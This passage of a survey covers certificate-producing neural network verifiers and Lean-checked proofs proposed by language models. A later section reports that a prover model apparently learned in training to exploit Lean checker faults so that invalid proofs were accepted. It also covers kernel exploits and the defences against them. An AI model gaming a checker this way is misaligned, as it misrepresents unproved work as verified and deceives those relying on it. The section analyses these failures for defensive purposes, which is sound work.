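| ReLU(x₂) ≥ 0 | 0.1 | 0.1·ReLU(x₂) ≥ 0 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.05 | −0.05·x₂ ≥ −0.05 |

Adding the three results to the constant 0.3 gives y ≥ 0.25. On the other half, the constraint x₁ ≤ 0 with multiplier 0.5 replaces the first row, and the bound is again 0.25.

Suppose a bug changes the first multiplier to 0.4. The results then account for only 0.4·x₁ of the 0.5·x₁ in y, so the sum is y ≥ 0.25 + 0.1·x₁. The checker rejects the leaf because the lower bound must be a plain number. The bug stops the verifier from proving a true property, but does not make the checker accept a false proof. The checker must also reject negative multipliers, which would reverse an inequality.

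Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints on a leaf rule out a violation. A linear-programming solver can produce these multipliers as it works, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

### Marabou's proof trees

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou. Each certificate is a tree with the same shape as the search tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds a vector of weights that leads to a contradiction. The tree doesn't record why the verifier split on a particular neuron, because the checker doesn't need that information.

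Marabou's weights differ slightly from the multipliers above. They apply to equations, and the checker then fills in the range of every variable that remains. On the same leaf, the equations are the definition of y and ReLU(x₁) − x₁ = 0. Giving the second one the weight w and adding it to the first produces

y + (w − 1)·ReLU(x₁) + (0.5 − w)·x₁ − 0.1·ReLU(x₂) + 0.05·x₂ − 0.3 = 0

Now assume the property fails, so y ≤ 0. With w = 1, the left-hand side is at most 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25, so it cannot equal zero, and the assumption is false. With w = 0.9, the maximum is still −0.25. With w = 0.2, it is 0.05, so the checker rejects the leaf. A wrong weight in this format gives a weaker bound or none, but never an invalid one, just as every permitted slope α gives a valid bound.

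The checker goes through the tree as follows.

1. It confirms that the root matches the query.
2. At each inner node, it confirms that the children are the two cases of one neuron, and it adds the matching constraints to each.
3. It confirms that every lemma in a node follows by one of a fixed list of rules.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the largest possible value is negative.

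Lemmas are necessary because verifiers also tighten ranges in ways that no linear equation can justify. For example, ReLU(z) ≤ 5 implies z ≤ 5. The certificate records this rule and a vector that proves ReLU(z) ≤ 5. Tightenings that linear equations can justify need no lemma, but one run can include many thousands of them, so Marabou keeps only two vectors per variable. These vectors derive the variable's current lower and upper limits directly from the limits in force at that node.

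### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, of which Marabou verified 113. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. But they switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% does not include any slowdown from doing so. Marabou also simplified each query before it began recording the proof, so a mistake at that stage would not show up in the certificate.

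The checker rejected only 77 of about 1.46 million leaves, but a proof fails if any of its leaves fails, and the 77 were spread over 16 of the 113 queries. An exact solver, cvc5, then proved every rejected leaf in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right and only the recorded weights were wrong, probably because of rounding. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the proof and a slow, exact one to repair the few leaves that fail.

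Certificate size is a bigger obstacle than time. A certificate grows with the search tree, and some true properties probably have no short proof, because proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Marabou also stores lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones the final proof will use.

#### Removing unused lemmas

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing unnecessary lemmas from proofs. Whenever the verifier closes a leaf, the method traces which lemmas the leaf's proof used, then which lemmas those used, and so on. It can then remove any lemma that no trace reached.

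A second step uses the slack in each proof. Suppose a lemma had tightened x₂ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 0.5 on the leaf above. The bound would be 0.275 with the lemma and 0.25 without it. Both are positive, so the leaf does not need the lemma, or anything that only this lemma depends on. The method drops the lemmas that contribute least first, for as long as the proof still works. This removes as many lemmas as possible from each proof, though not necessarily from the whole tree.

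The table shows averages over the queries that every version solved. A proof's size is its number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Solving before (s) | Solving after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 266 | 295 |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 87 | 93 |
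| CORA digit classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | 1,278 | 1,583 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 61 | 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sentence classifier | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The digit classifier is a warning against assuming that checking is always quick. Before minimisation, checking its proofs took longer than finding them.

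Smaller proofs also let the tool finish more queries. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Tracing dependencies eliminated these failures and raised the number of verified properties from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now timed out. Adding the second step made the proofs smaller but lowered the number verified to 104.

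Even so, certificate-producing Marabou is far behind the fastest verifiers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes each. It had a graphics processor and produced no certificates, while Marabou used one processor core. The 2025 experiments include only four competition benchmarks because certificate-producing Marabou could not reasonably handle the others.

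The checking also has a gap. Isac and colleagues list checking the lemmas' proofs as future work, which implies that the checker in their experiments accepted lemmas without checking their proofs. A false lemma could then make a leaf with a counterexample look impossible.

### Proofs about a smaller network

If proofs are too large, one remedy is to prove the property for a simpler network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates with two parts. One part proves that the simpler network allows every behaviour of the original, and the other proves that the property holds for the simpler network.

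They take the simplification from CORA, a verifier that removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to cover whatever those neurons could have contributed. On the small network, the neuron fed by x₂ outputs something between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.1. Replacing it with the interval from 0 to 0.1 gives

y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂ + p, where 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.1

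The first part of the certificate only has to confirm the neuron's range and one multiplication. The second part is an ordinary proof tree for a network with one ReLU neuron. Marabou can produce this tree by treating p as an extra input. The bound on both halves is still 0.25.

The method also saves computation by first running any fast verifier on the simpler network, without recording a proof. The slower tool produces a proof only if the fast verifier succeeds. If the fast verifier instead finds a spurious counterexample, the method refines the network, as in CEGAR.

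A mistake in the paper's worked example shows why the first part matters. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, but the constraints for Marabou use the range given for the network's output, −0.05 to 0.45. A checker that recomputed the interval would detect the error. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and have not yet measured how much space or time it saves.

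### A verified checker

A certificate is only as reliable as its checker. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could contain bugs, and rounding could make it accept a bound that is slightly too weak. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) presents a version rewritten in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This version computes with exact numbers of unlimited length, so it does not round.

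Because the program and its proof are in the same system, the researchers can also try to prove the checker correct. The main theorem would state that if the checker accepts a leaf's weights, no values within the given ranges satisfy all of the leaf's equations. A second theorem would cover the lemmas. By 2023 they had proved the supporting facts about linear algebra but had not proved either theorem. Isac and colleagues cite a later certified checker from the same group that also checks lemmas.

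Exact checking takes longer. The Imandra checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ one, though it took less than 40 minutes on every example. Its faster modes, some of which accept parts of a proof without checking them, give up some of the assurance the checker was written to provide. When it runs in full and the theorems hold, the remaining trusted base is mainly Imandra itself, the compiler, the code that reads the files, and the query.

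Certificates of this type do not cover rounding in the deployed network. The equations describe exact arithmetic, so even a perfect proof would not rule out the counterexamples that Jia and Rinard found.

### Why the fastest verifiers lack certificates

The competition descriptions of the top three tools in 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, do not mention certificates. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, but the competition description of NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, does not mention proofs.

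In principle, a tool like α,β-CROWN already computes the numbers a certificate needs. In the small network's certificate, the multiplier on the split condition x₁ ≥ 0 corresponds to β, and the constraint ReLU(x₂) ≥ 0 is the relaxation ReLU(x₂) ≥ α·x₂ with α = 0. A verifier could output these numbers at each leaf, and a checker could then recompute the sum exactly.

One difficulty is the number of slopes. With one slope per neuron and leaf, a network with 3,172 ReLU neurons and a tree with 100,000 leaves requires about 317 million. Each relaxation also depends on the range of its neuron, and that range must be proved too.

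Another difficulty, which Isac and colleagues point out, is that bound propagation relies on relaxations that someone has to prove valid, whereas Marabou's leaves contain only linear equations. For a ReLU, this proof takes a few lines of algebra. A tool that also supports sigmoids, sines and attention needs a checker with a correct rule for each.

### Proving the verifier's rules once

Those rules are the same for every query, so it may be simpler to prove them in advance. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool for doing this. The developer writes the verifier's rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language designed for the purpose, and ProveSound either proves them sound for all networks or finds an error.

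Each rule is an abstract transformer, which computes limits on a neuron's output from limits on its inputs. DeepPoly, a widely used method closely related to CROWN, keeps two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron, one of each below its value and one above. For an unstable ReLU, its rule is sound if

0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l) for all l < 0 < u and all z between l and u

This statement has only three unknowns, and an automatic solver for such formulas can prove or disprove it. If a developer forgot the −l in the numerator, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = −1, where the supposed upper limit is −0.5 but ReLU(z) is 0.

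Rules for whole layers are harder to check because a neuron can have any number of inputs, and DeepPoly tightens its limits by substituting expressions backwards through any number of layers. ProveSound uses a symbolic network, a small fragment of unknown neurons about which the solver may assume only that their current limits are valid. Describing every possible network to the solver would not work, since even 10,000 neurons allow about 100 million connections. For the backward substitution, the developer states a condition, such as that the expression never exceeds the neuron's true value. If the condition holds at the start and each substitution preserves it, it holds after any number of layers.

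ConstraintFlow separates the rules from the order in which the verifier applies them and from the point at which it stops substituting. A developer can therefore use any heuristic to choose the order and stopping point, trading precision for speed, without a new proof. Singh and colleagues used ProveSound to prove existing and new rules correct and to detect errors in others. The results hold for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer.

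ProveSound checks the mathematics, which its designers separated from the program code. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and complex for this kind of proof. The two approaches therefore catch different errors.

| Error | Certificate with an exact checker | Rules proved with ProveSound |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong formula for a relaxation | Caught when a proof relies on it | Caught before the first query |
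| A bug in the code that applies a correct formula | Caught | Missed |
| A subproblem lost during the search | Caught | Missed |
| Rounding in the verifier | Caught | Missed |
| A misread query | Caught only if the checker reads the original files correctly | Missed |
| Different rounding in the deployed network | Missed | Missed |

ProveSound has the advantage of adding no computation to a query. Certificates for bound propagation also lack a list of relaxation rules that a checker can safely accept, and ProveSound could supply one.

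### Rules proposed by a language model

If a tool can check rules automatically, it doesn't matter where the rules come from. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), a language model writes the rules, called abstract transformers, and ProveSound accepts or rejects them.

The prompt describes the function, the type of limits required and the grammar of ConstraintFlow, with two verified transformers as examples. The model returns several candidates. A parser looks for mistakes such as undefined names or missing brackets, and a second model repairs what it can. ProveSound then proves each remaining candidate sound or returns a counterexample. If none is sound, the system adds the candidate closest to soundness and its counterexample to the next prompt. A cost function measures this distance and is zero for any sound rule. The loop ends when the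 cost reaches zero or after a fixed number of attempts.

One of their test cases is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They chose it because they knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that is sound for every range, so the model could not just reproduce one. For inputs from −5 to 5, the line (z + 5)/8 is a valid upper limit, and it equals 1 at z = 3, where the function reaches 1. A natural guess is the straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the range, which is (z + 5)/10, but this is not valid because it is only 0.8 at z = 3.

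The system found a sound rule for HardSigmoid using Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Gu and colleagues report that the system's rules are about as precise as hand-made ones for common functions, and that it finds precise rules for complicated functions that had none. They prove that, under certain conditions, the value of the cost function falls at each step and the search reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps.

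The cost function measures only soundness. A rule that always bounds HardSigmoid between 0 and 1 has a cost of zero but would prove very little, so precision needs a separate test. A mistake in ProveSound would also do more harm than a mistake in checking a single certificate, because the verifier would reuse the unsound rule in every later proof.

### What vibecheck's record supports

Vibecheck, an entry in the 2026 competition, is a verifier that was written entirely by a language model and has no checker to confirm its results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that the programmer describes what the code should do and does not read all of it closely. The tool combines several published methods, including slope optimisation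 in the style of α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that is described as "maybe new" in the tool's description.

It came second in the main track with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0, and also came second in the extended track. Like PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, it has no entry in the table of incorrect results.

The record is very good evidence for its 1,161 "falsified" verdicts, because the organisers ran the network on each counterexample.

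Vibecheck's 1,947 "verified" verdicts are harder to check, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool falsifies the property. α,β-CROWN falsified 1,182 properties, and vibecheck found counterexamples to nearly as many, so on most false properties it had the right answer without needing a proof. These totals imply at least 21 false properties on which vibecheck found no counterexample and a false proof could have been detected (a few borderline counterexamples might change the number slightly). It made no false claim on any of them, though on some it may have run out of time. Even if those were 21 independent trials, zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-proof rate of up to 13% on such properties.

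Agreement with other tools is further evidence that Vibecheck's proofs are correct. Of the 3,373 queries in the main track, α,β-CROWN did not falsify 2,191, and it verified 1,982 of those. Borderline cases aside, Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs must also be among the 2,191, so α,β-CROWN verified at least 1,738 of the queries that Vibecheck proved, or 89%. Vibecheck's description does not mention auto_LiRPA, which makes a shared coding error less likely. But Vibecheck uses some of the same published methods as α,β-CROWN, and the language model may have learned from the code of existing verifiers, so the two tools' mistakes are not fully independent.

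Nearly all of vibecheck's competition proofs are therefore probably correct. The record gives much less reason to trust vibecheck on networks with unusual layers, where few other tools produce an answer to compare with. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also had strong records when SoundnessBench exposed their error in handling overlapping pooling windows. Reading the code would help, but it is slow, and any later change could introduce a new bug.

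With certificates, a user could trust a single verdict on a new network without knowing anything about vibecheck's history. The same coding agent could write the code that records the proofs, since the checker would reject its mistakes.

Ladner and colleagues name proof checking as a longer-term goal for the competition, which would then require a proof for every "verified" verdict. SobolBox would no longer get credit for unproved answers, and doubts like those about ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs would be settled. The change would also raise practical questions, such as which proof format to use and how long the organisers should spend checking a proof that took a few minutes to find.

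## Language models that propose proofs for a machine to check

In Gu and colleagues' system, a language model proposes bounding rules and ProveSound checks them. A language model can also propose a mathematical proof, a loop invariant or a control law, and the checker can be an automatic solver or a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Most of the systems below use a proof assistant called Lean.

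To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or a model writes a script of tactics, which are commands that simplify the goal, apply a known lemma or run a small search. Lean's front end turns the script into a proof term that records every inference, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the term. If the kernel is correct, it rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic or model produces. If an author fills a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", Lean compiles the file but issues a warning.

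Suppose a loop proposes candidate proofs of a statement, runs each one through a sound checker and gives up after a set number. If the checker accepts a candidate, the statement has a proof. If it rejects them all, the statement may still have one. A better proposer finds more proofs, but Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that no proposer can make the loop find a proof of every provable statement before it gives up. Such a loop would decide which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that.

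### One loop, step by step

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) applies this arrangement to control systems. To prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state, a language model proposes a barrier function W, which must be zero or more at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing wherever it equals zero. If W meets these conditions, the system cannot become unsafe, because W would have to fall below zero, and it increases whenever it reaches zero.

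In their example, a point moves in the plane according to

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀ and x₂′ = −0.3·x₁ − 0.2·(1 + cos x₁)·x₂ − 0.1·x₁³ + u₁

The controller sets u₀ and u₁, each between −1 and 1. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of (2, 2).

1. The user supplies the equations and the starting and unsafe sets. No later step may change or relax them.
2. The model proposes a candidate, here W = 1 − x₁² − x₂² with the controls u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).
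3. Ordinary code turns the candidate into four claims: one says that the controls stay in range, and the others are the three conditions on W. A Lean proof, written in advance, shows that such claims imply safety.
4. A quick test on sampled states rejects the candidate if any claim fails. Passing the test proves nothing.
5. Automatic solvers search for a counterexample to each claim for up to 30 seconds. Here they prove the first three claims. The last contains a cosine, and the only solver that can handle it on an unbounded plane times out.
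6. The model writes a Lean proof of the remaining claim, whose statement it cannot edit. Its first attempt uses the wrong name for a lemma, and its second has a mismatched argument. With Lean's error messages as a guide, the third attempt succeeds.
7. An audit rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or relies on an axiom outside Lean's standard ones.

The proof in step 6 is short enough to follow by hand. W is zero on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, and its rate of change there is

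2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2·x₁² − 1.4)·x₁x₂ + 0.4·(1 + cos x₁)·x₂²

Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The last term is never negative. W therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

If a candidate fails, the system returns the counterexample or the last error message to the model, which may propose up to five candidates. The full system verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when it used only the first candidate and no feedback. More detailed feedback led to more repairs. Of 26 claims whose first Lean proof had failed, the model repaired one when the feedback reported only the failure, 17 when it included Lean's raw output, and 21 when the system also classified the error and looked up similar lemma names.

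Keeping the statement fixed also affected the results. On a subset of 51 problems, earlier tools verified 19 under their own conditions, which sometimes leave out a region around the origin or accept approximate answers. Only 11 of those 19 results held under the original conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 problems.

However, the kernel checked only part of this work. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 claims behind the 81 verified problems, and the figures imply that 52 of the 81 rely on solvers for every claim. A bug in a solver, or in the translation to its input format, could produce a false verdict. When Cao and colleagues sent every claim to Lean instead, 64 of the 81 candidates passed, at roughly ten minutes each, so a user who trusts only the kernel would lose 17 results.

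### Which failures may rule out an option for good

Many language-model systems respond to a failed check by starting again or revising the latest step, although the mistake may lie much earlier. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search controller that uses the checker to identify which decisions caused the failure. The checker returns a conflict, a set of decisions that no correct solution contains in full. The controller stores the conflict, goes back to the most recent decision in it, and never tries that combination again.

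Their example is the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, and ends at 14. The checker tries every way of combining the 4, 4 and 6 that remain after the first step. None gives 24, so the first step alone is a conflict, and the controller goes straight back to it. A new attempt gives 6/(1 − 3/4) = 24.

If a language model had wrongly identified the step 3/4 as the cause of a conflict, and the controller had banned it permanently, the search would have lost that solution. CORE therefore uses a model's judgment only to order the search, and prunes permanently only when the checker has certified the conflict. Branch and bound needs the same restriction, so a learned model may postpone a leaf but not close it. Even if four sampled candidates all fail, the earlier decisions could still lead to a solution unless those four were the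 only legal options.

Song and colleagues prove that CORE never prunes a correct solution and always finds one if it exists, under six assumptions:

- every stored conflict is sound
- the search has finite depth and finitely many options
- the proposer eventually lists every legal option
- the checker never rejects the beginning of a correct solution
- the final check is exact
- no budget stops the run early

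In the experiments, language models were asked for four candidates per decision, and each run stopped after 32 calls to the checker. The theorem's guarantee of finding a solution therefore doesn't apply to those runs, but because the conflicts are sound, storing them still never removes a correct answer.

On graph-colouring puzzles with 30 vertices, CORE needed a median of 134.5 checks, compared with 223.5 for a search that always went back one step. Across five reasoning and coding benchmarks, it solved 75.9% of problems with a small language model, while Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, solved 72.5%. CORE's benchmark scores may be inflated. As printed, the algorithm keeps searching when the final check rejects an answer, and on the two mathematics benchmarks that check compares the answer with the dataset's solution. If the experiments ran this way, CORE could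 have kept guessing on those two benchmarks until it was right.

### How many attempts to expect

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long such a loop will take. It models a pipeline with four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and running a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the pipeline retries a stage until it succeeds. On average, a stage then takes 1/δ attempts and the whole pipeline takes 4/δ, which is eight attempts when δ = 0.5.

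In the model, 4/δ is the exact average number of attempts, not an upper bound, and many runs take longer. At δ = 0.1 the average is 40, but about one run in a hundred needs more than 97 attempts. Dantas and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of very long runs, intended for setting timeouts. It puts the probability of needing more than 97 attempts at no more than about 0.15%, but the actual probability is nearly seven times that. The formula leaves out a factor that grows with the length of the run, which is needed because failures can occur in any of the four stages.

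The model's assumptions are a bigger problem:

- **All stages are equally hard.** If three stages succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the true average is 13.3 attempts. Putting the average success rate of 70% into the formula gives 5.7.
- **Retries are independent.** In LLM2Cert, a model that learned only that its proof had failed repaired one proof in 26, so the chance of success depends heavily on what the model learns from the previous attempt.
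- **Success is always possible.** If the property is false, or the proof is beyond the model, the loop never finishes. LLM2Cert left 24 of its 105 problems unsolved.

Dantas and colleagues take typical values of δ from published success rates, such as 47.9% for Baldur, a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. That figure is the share of theorems that Baldur proved, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It would be the same if Baldur always proved those theorems and never proved the rest, and then retrying would not help.

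The 90,000 trials that support the bound used random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, with no language model or verifier. Their results were therefore certain to agree with the theorem and do not test these assumptions. Dantas and colleagues leave tests on real systems for future work. Until then, a team could measure each stage's success rate on tasks it knows to be solvable and add up the separate averages.

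### Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and automatic provers settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. Lean checked every result, so the project could accept contributions from untrusted sources without anyone reviewing them by hand.

In 2026, language models began to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In October, OpenAI published a catalogue of about 720 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could have errors. Kang and Kim single out a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. OpenAI also reported resolutions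 of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and of the local smoothing conjecture. Pan, Tan and colleagues (2026) mention both in *Algebraic World Model*.

A Lean proof greatly reduces what a human reader has to check. For one release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader who wants to confirm the translation into Lean has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

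### Proposers that exploit the checker

A proposer that makes random mistakes is unlikely to find a flaw in the checker. The risk is greater when training or search rewards a model for every accepted proof, because the model gets the same reward for an invalid proof that the checker accepts as for a valid one. If the model cannot prove a theorem, it can get the reward only by exploiting a flaw.

Before version 4.20.0, a fault in Lean's front end could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this fault. The only evidence is the finished proofs, which don't show when the model learned to exploit the fault. It probably learned to do so in training, because its reinforcement learning rewarded proofs that Lean accepted.

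In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) found more such proofs when they ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. The proofs compiled and contained no visible "sorry", but they still depended on the axiom behind it. With plain sampling, the audit removed 4 proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With a tree search that used Lean's verdicts as a reward, it removed 11 and 19, respectively. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search method. They evaluated proofs with Lean 4.15.0, which still had the front-end fault, so an upgrade would probably have prevented many of these false successes.

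#### Audits and comparator

An axiom audit lists everything a proof assumes without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom is a reason to reject the proof or look more closely. For example, one Lean tactic adds an axiom that requires trusting the whole compiler, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks ban or restrict the tactic.

The audit is also a program and can fail. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that Lean's built-in commands for listing axioms are part of the user interface and may have bugs. Rute proposed a separate tool that would compare a candidate proof with a trusted copy of the theorem, so that an untrusted agent could not alter the theorem's statement.

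Lean now has a tool of this kind, called comparator. The user states the theorem in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and the proposer supplies a proof in another file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and has a kernel check the exported version outside the sandbox, where malicious code in the proof can't interfere. It can also run nanoda, a separately written kernel, which is off in the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator with external checkers for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

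#### Faults in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found five ways to make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so any of the five would have allowed a proof of any theorem. The table shows which defence rejects each false proof.

| First fixed in | Found by | Defence that works |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
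| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Nanoda, if up to date |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Any kernel that does not run on Lean's own runtime, such as nanoda |

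The first fault mattered little in practice. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could use it only from inside the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks already existed. The second was more serious because it also worked against comparator, as *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed this second fault. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix one hour after receiving a report of it.

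*Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* was the first release to list fixes for the three faults that Selsam reported. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists the faults again, along with further protective checks, and attributes their discovery to adversarial testing with AI. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a public wager about whether models will learn to exploit such faults, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of them on purpose.

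All three require deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs people wrote in the ordinary way. They matter when the proof comes from an untrusted source, such as a language model under pressure to succeed.

Independent kernels would have stopped most of these attacks, but their bugs can overlap. Nanoda accepted the false proof from one of the August faults. For the July fault, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the official kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs therefore protect well against accidents but less well against a proposer that can study both. Some checkers are also less independent than they look. According to Lean's catalogue of checkers, Lean4Lean is a translation of the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

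A more lasting defence is to prove the kernel correct. Kang and Kim point out that no number of passed tests can establish that a kernel accepts only valid proofs, because that claim covers every possible input. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs for parts of a Lean kernel, and this work uncovered a soundness bug, but there is still no complete proof.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel does not check that a theorem means what its author intended. The simplest failure is a vacuous theorem, whose assumptions contradict each other. For example, if a neural network query requires inputs to satisfy both x ≥ 0.7 and x ≤ 0.3, no input qualifies, so a sound verifier can correctly report any property as verified.

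Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a less obvious case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The Lean version of one problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption could not hold, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

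Lean's conventions cause other errors. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 with machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Some warnings are duplicates because several versions contain the same problems.

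Such checks cannot determine what the author meant, and human auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. Omitting it makes the Lean statement more general than the exercise, but the statement is still true. Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which guarantees that every subspace has a complement, and a complement of the map's null space is the subspace that the exercise asks for.

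#### When the model also writes the rules

The problem is harder when the model has to work out the rules of the world it reasons about. Pan and colleagues' system plays unfamiliar video games, writes down the rules it infers and uses them to prove in Lean that a level is impossible within a given budget of actions. It assigns each game state w a number V(w) such that

V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(next state) for every legal move, and V(w) ≤ 0 at the goal

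Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that the sequence requires a budget of at least the value of V at the starting state. If the available budget is smaller, the level is impossible.

The system produced a valid Lean proof in all six runs, but only four of its six cost limits matched the real game. In the other two runs, the inferred rules were wrong, even though the system tests its rules against every move it has recorded. If the rules omit a low-cost move, the proof does not cover that move, and the kernel cannot detect the omission. A proof carries over to the game only if the rules reproduce every lowest-cost winning sequence, which Lean cannot check.

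The system corrected both limits after people who knew the right answer told it that a cheaper win existed. Users of such a system often won't know the right answer. The method still did better than unaided models. Claude Opus 5.5 found the right limit in one of its six runs, GPT-6 Astra never found it, and neither produced a proof.

### Learned verifiers

Some systems use a trained model to judge proofs or reasoning steps. Such a verifier can handle informal arguments that a kernel cannot check, but it makes errors, and the chance that it accepts an incorrect proof grows with the number of attempts. If it accepts each incorrect proof with a probability of 1%, independently each time, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 63% after 100 incorrect proofs and nearly 100% after 1,000. Training a proposer against the verifier raises the error rate, because the proposer learns which kinds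 of incorrect proof the verifier accepts.

A correct kernel rejects every incorrect proof, however many a model submits. Kernels can have bugs, as Lean's did, but developers can find and fix a bug, then recheck all the old proofs. A learned verifier's errors rarely have a single cause that developers can remove, and retraining may replace old errors with new ones.

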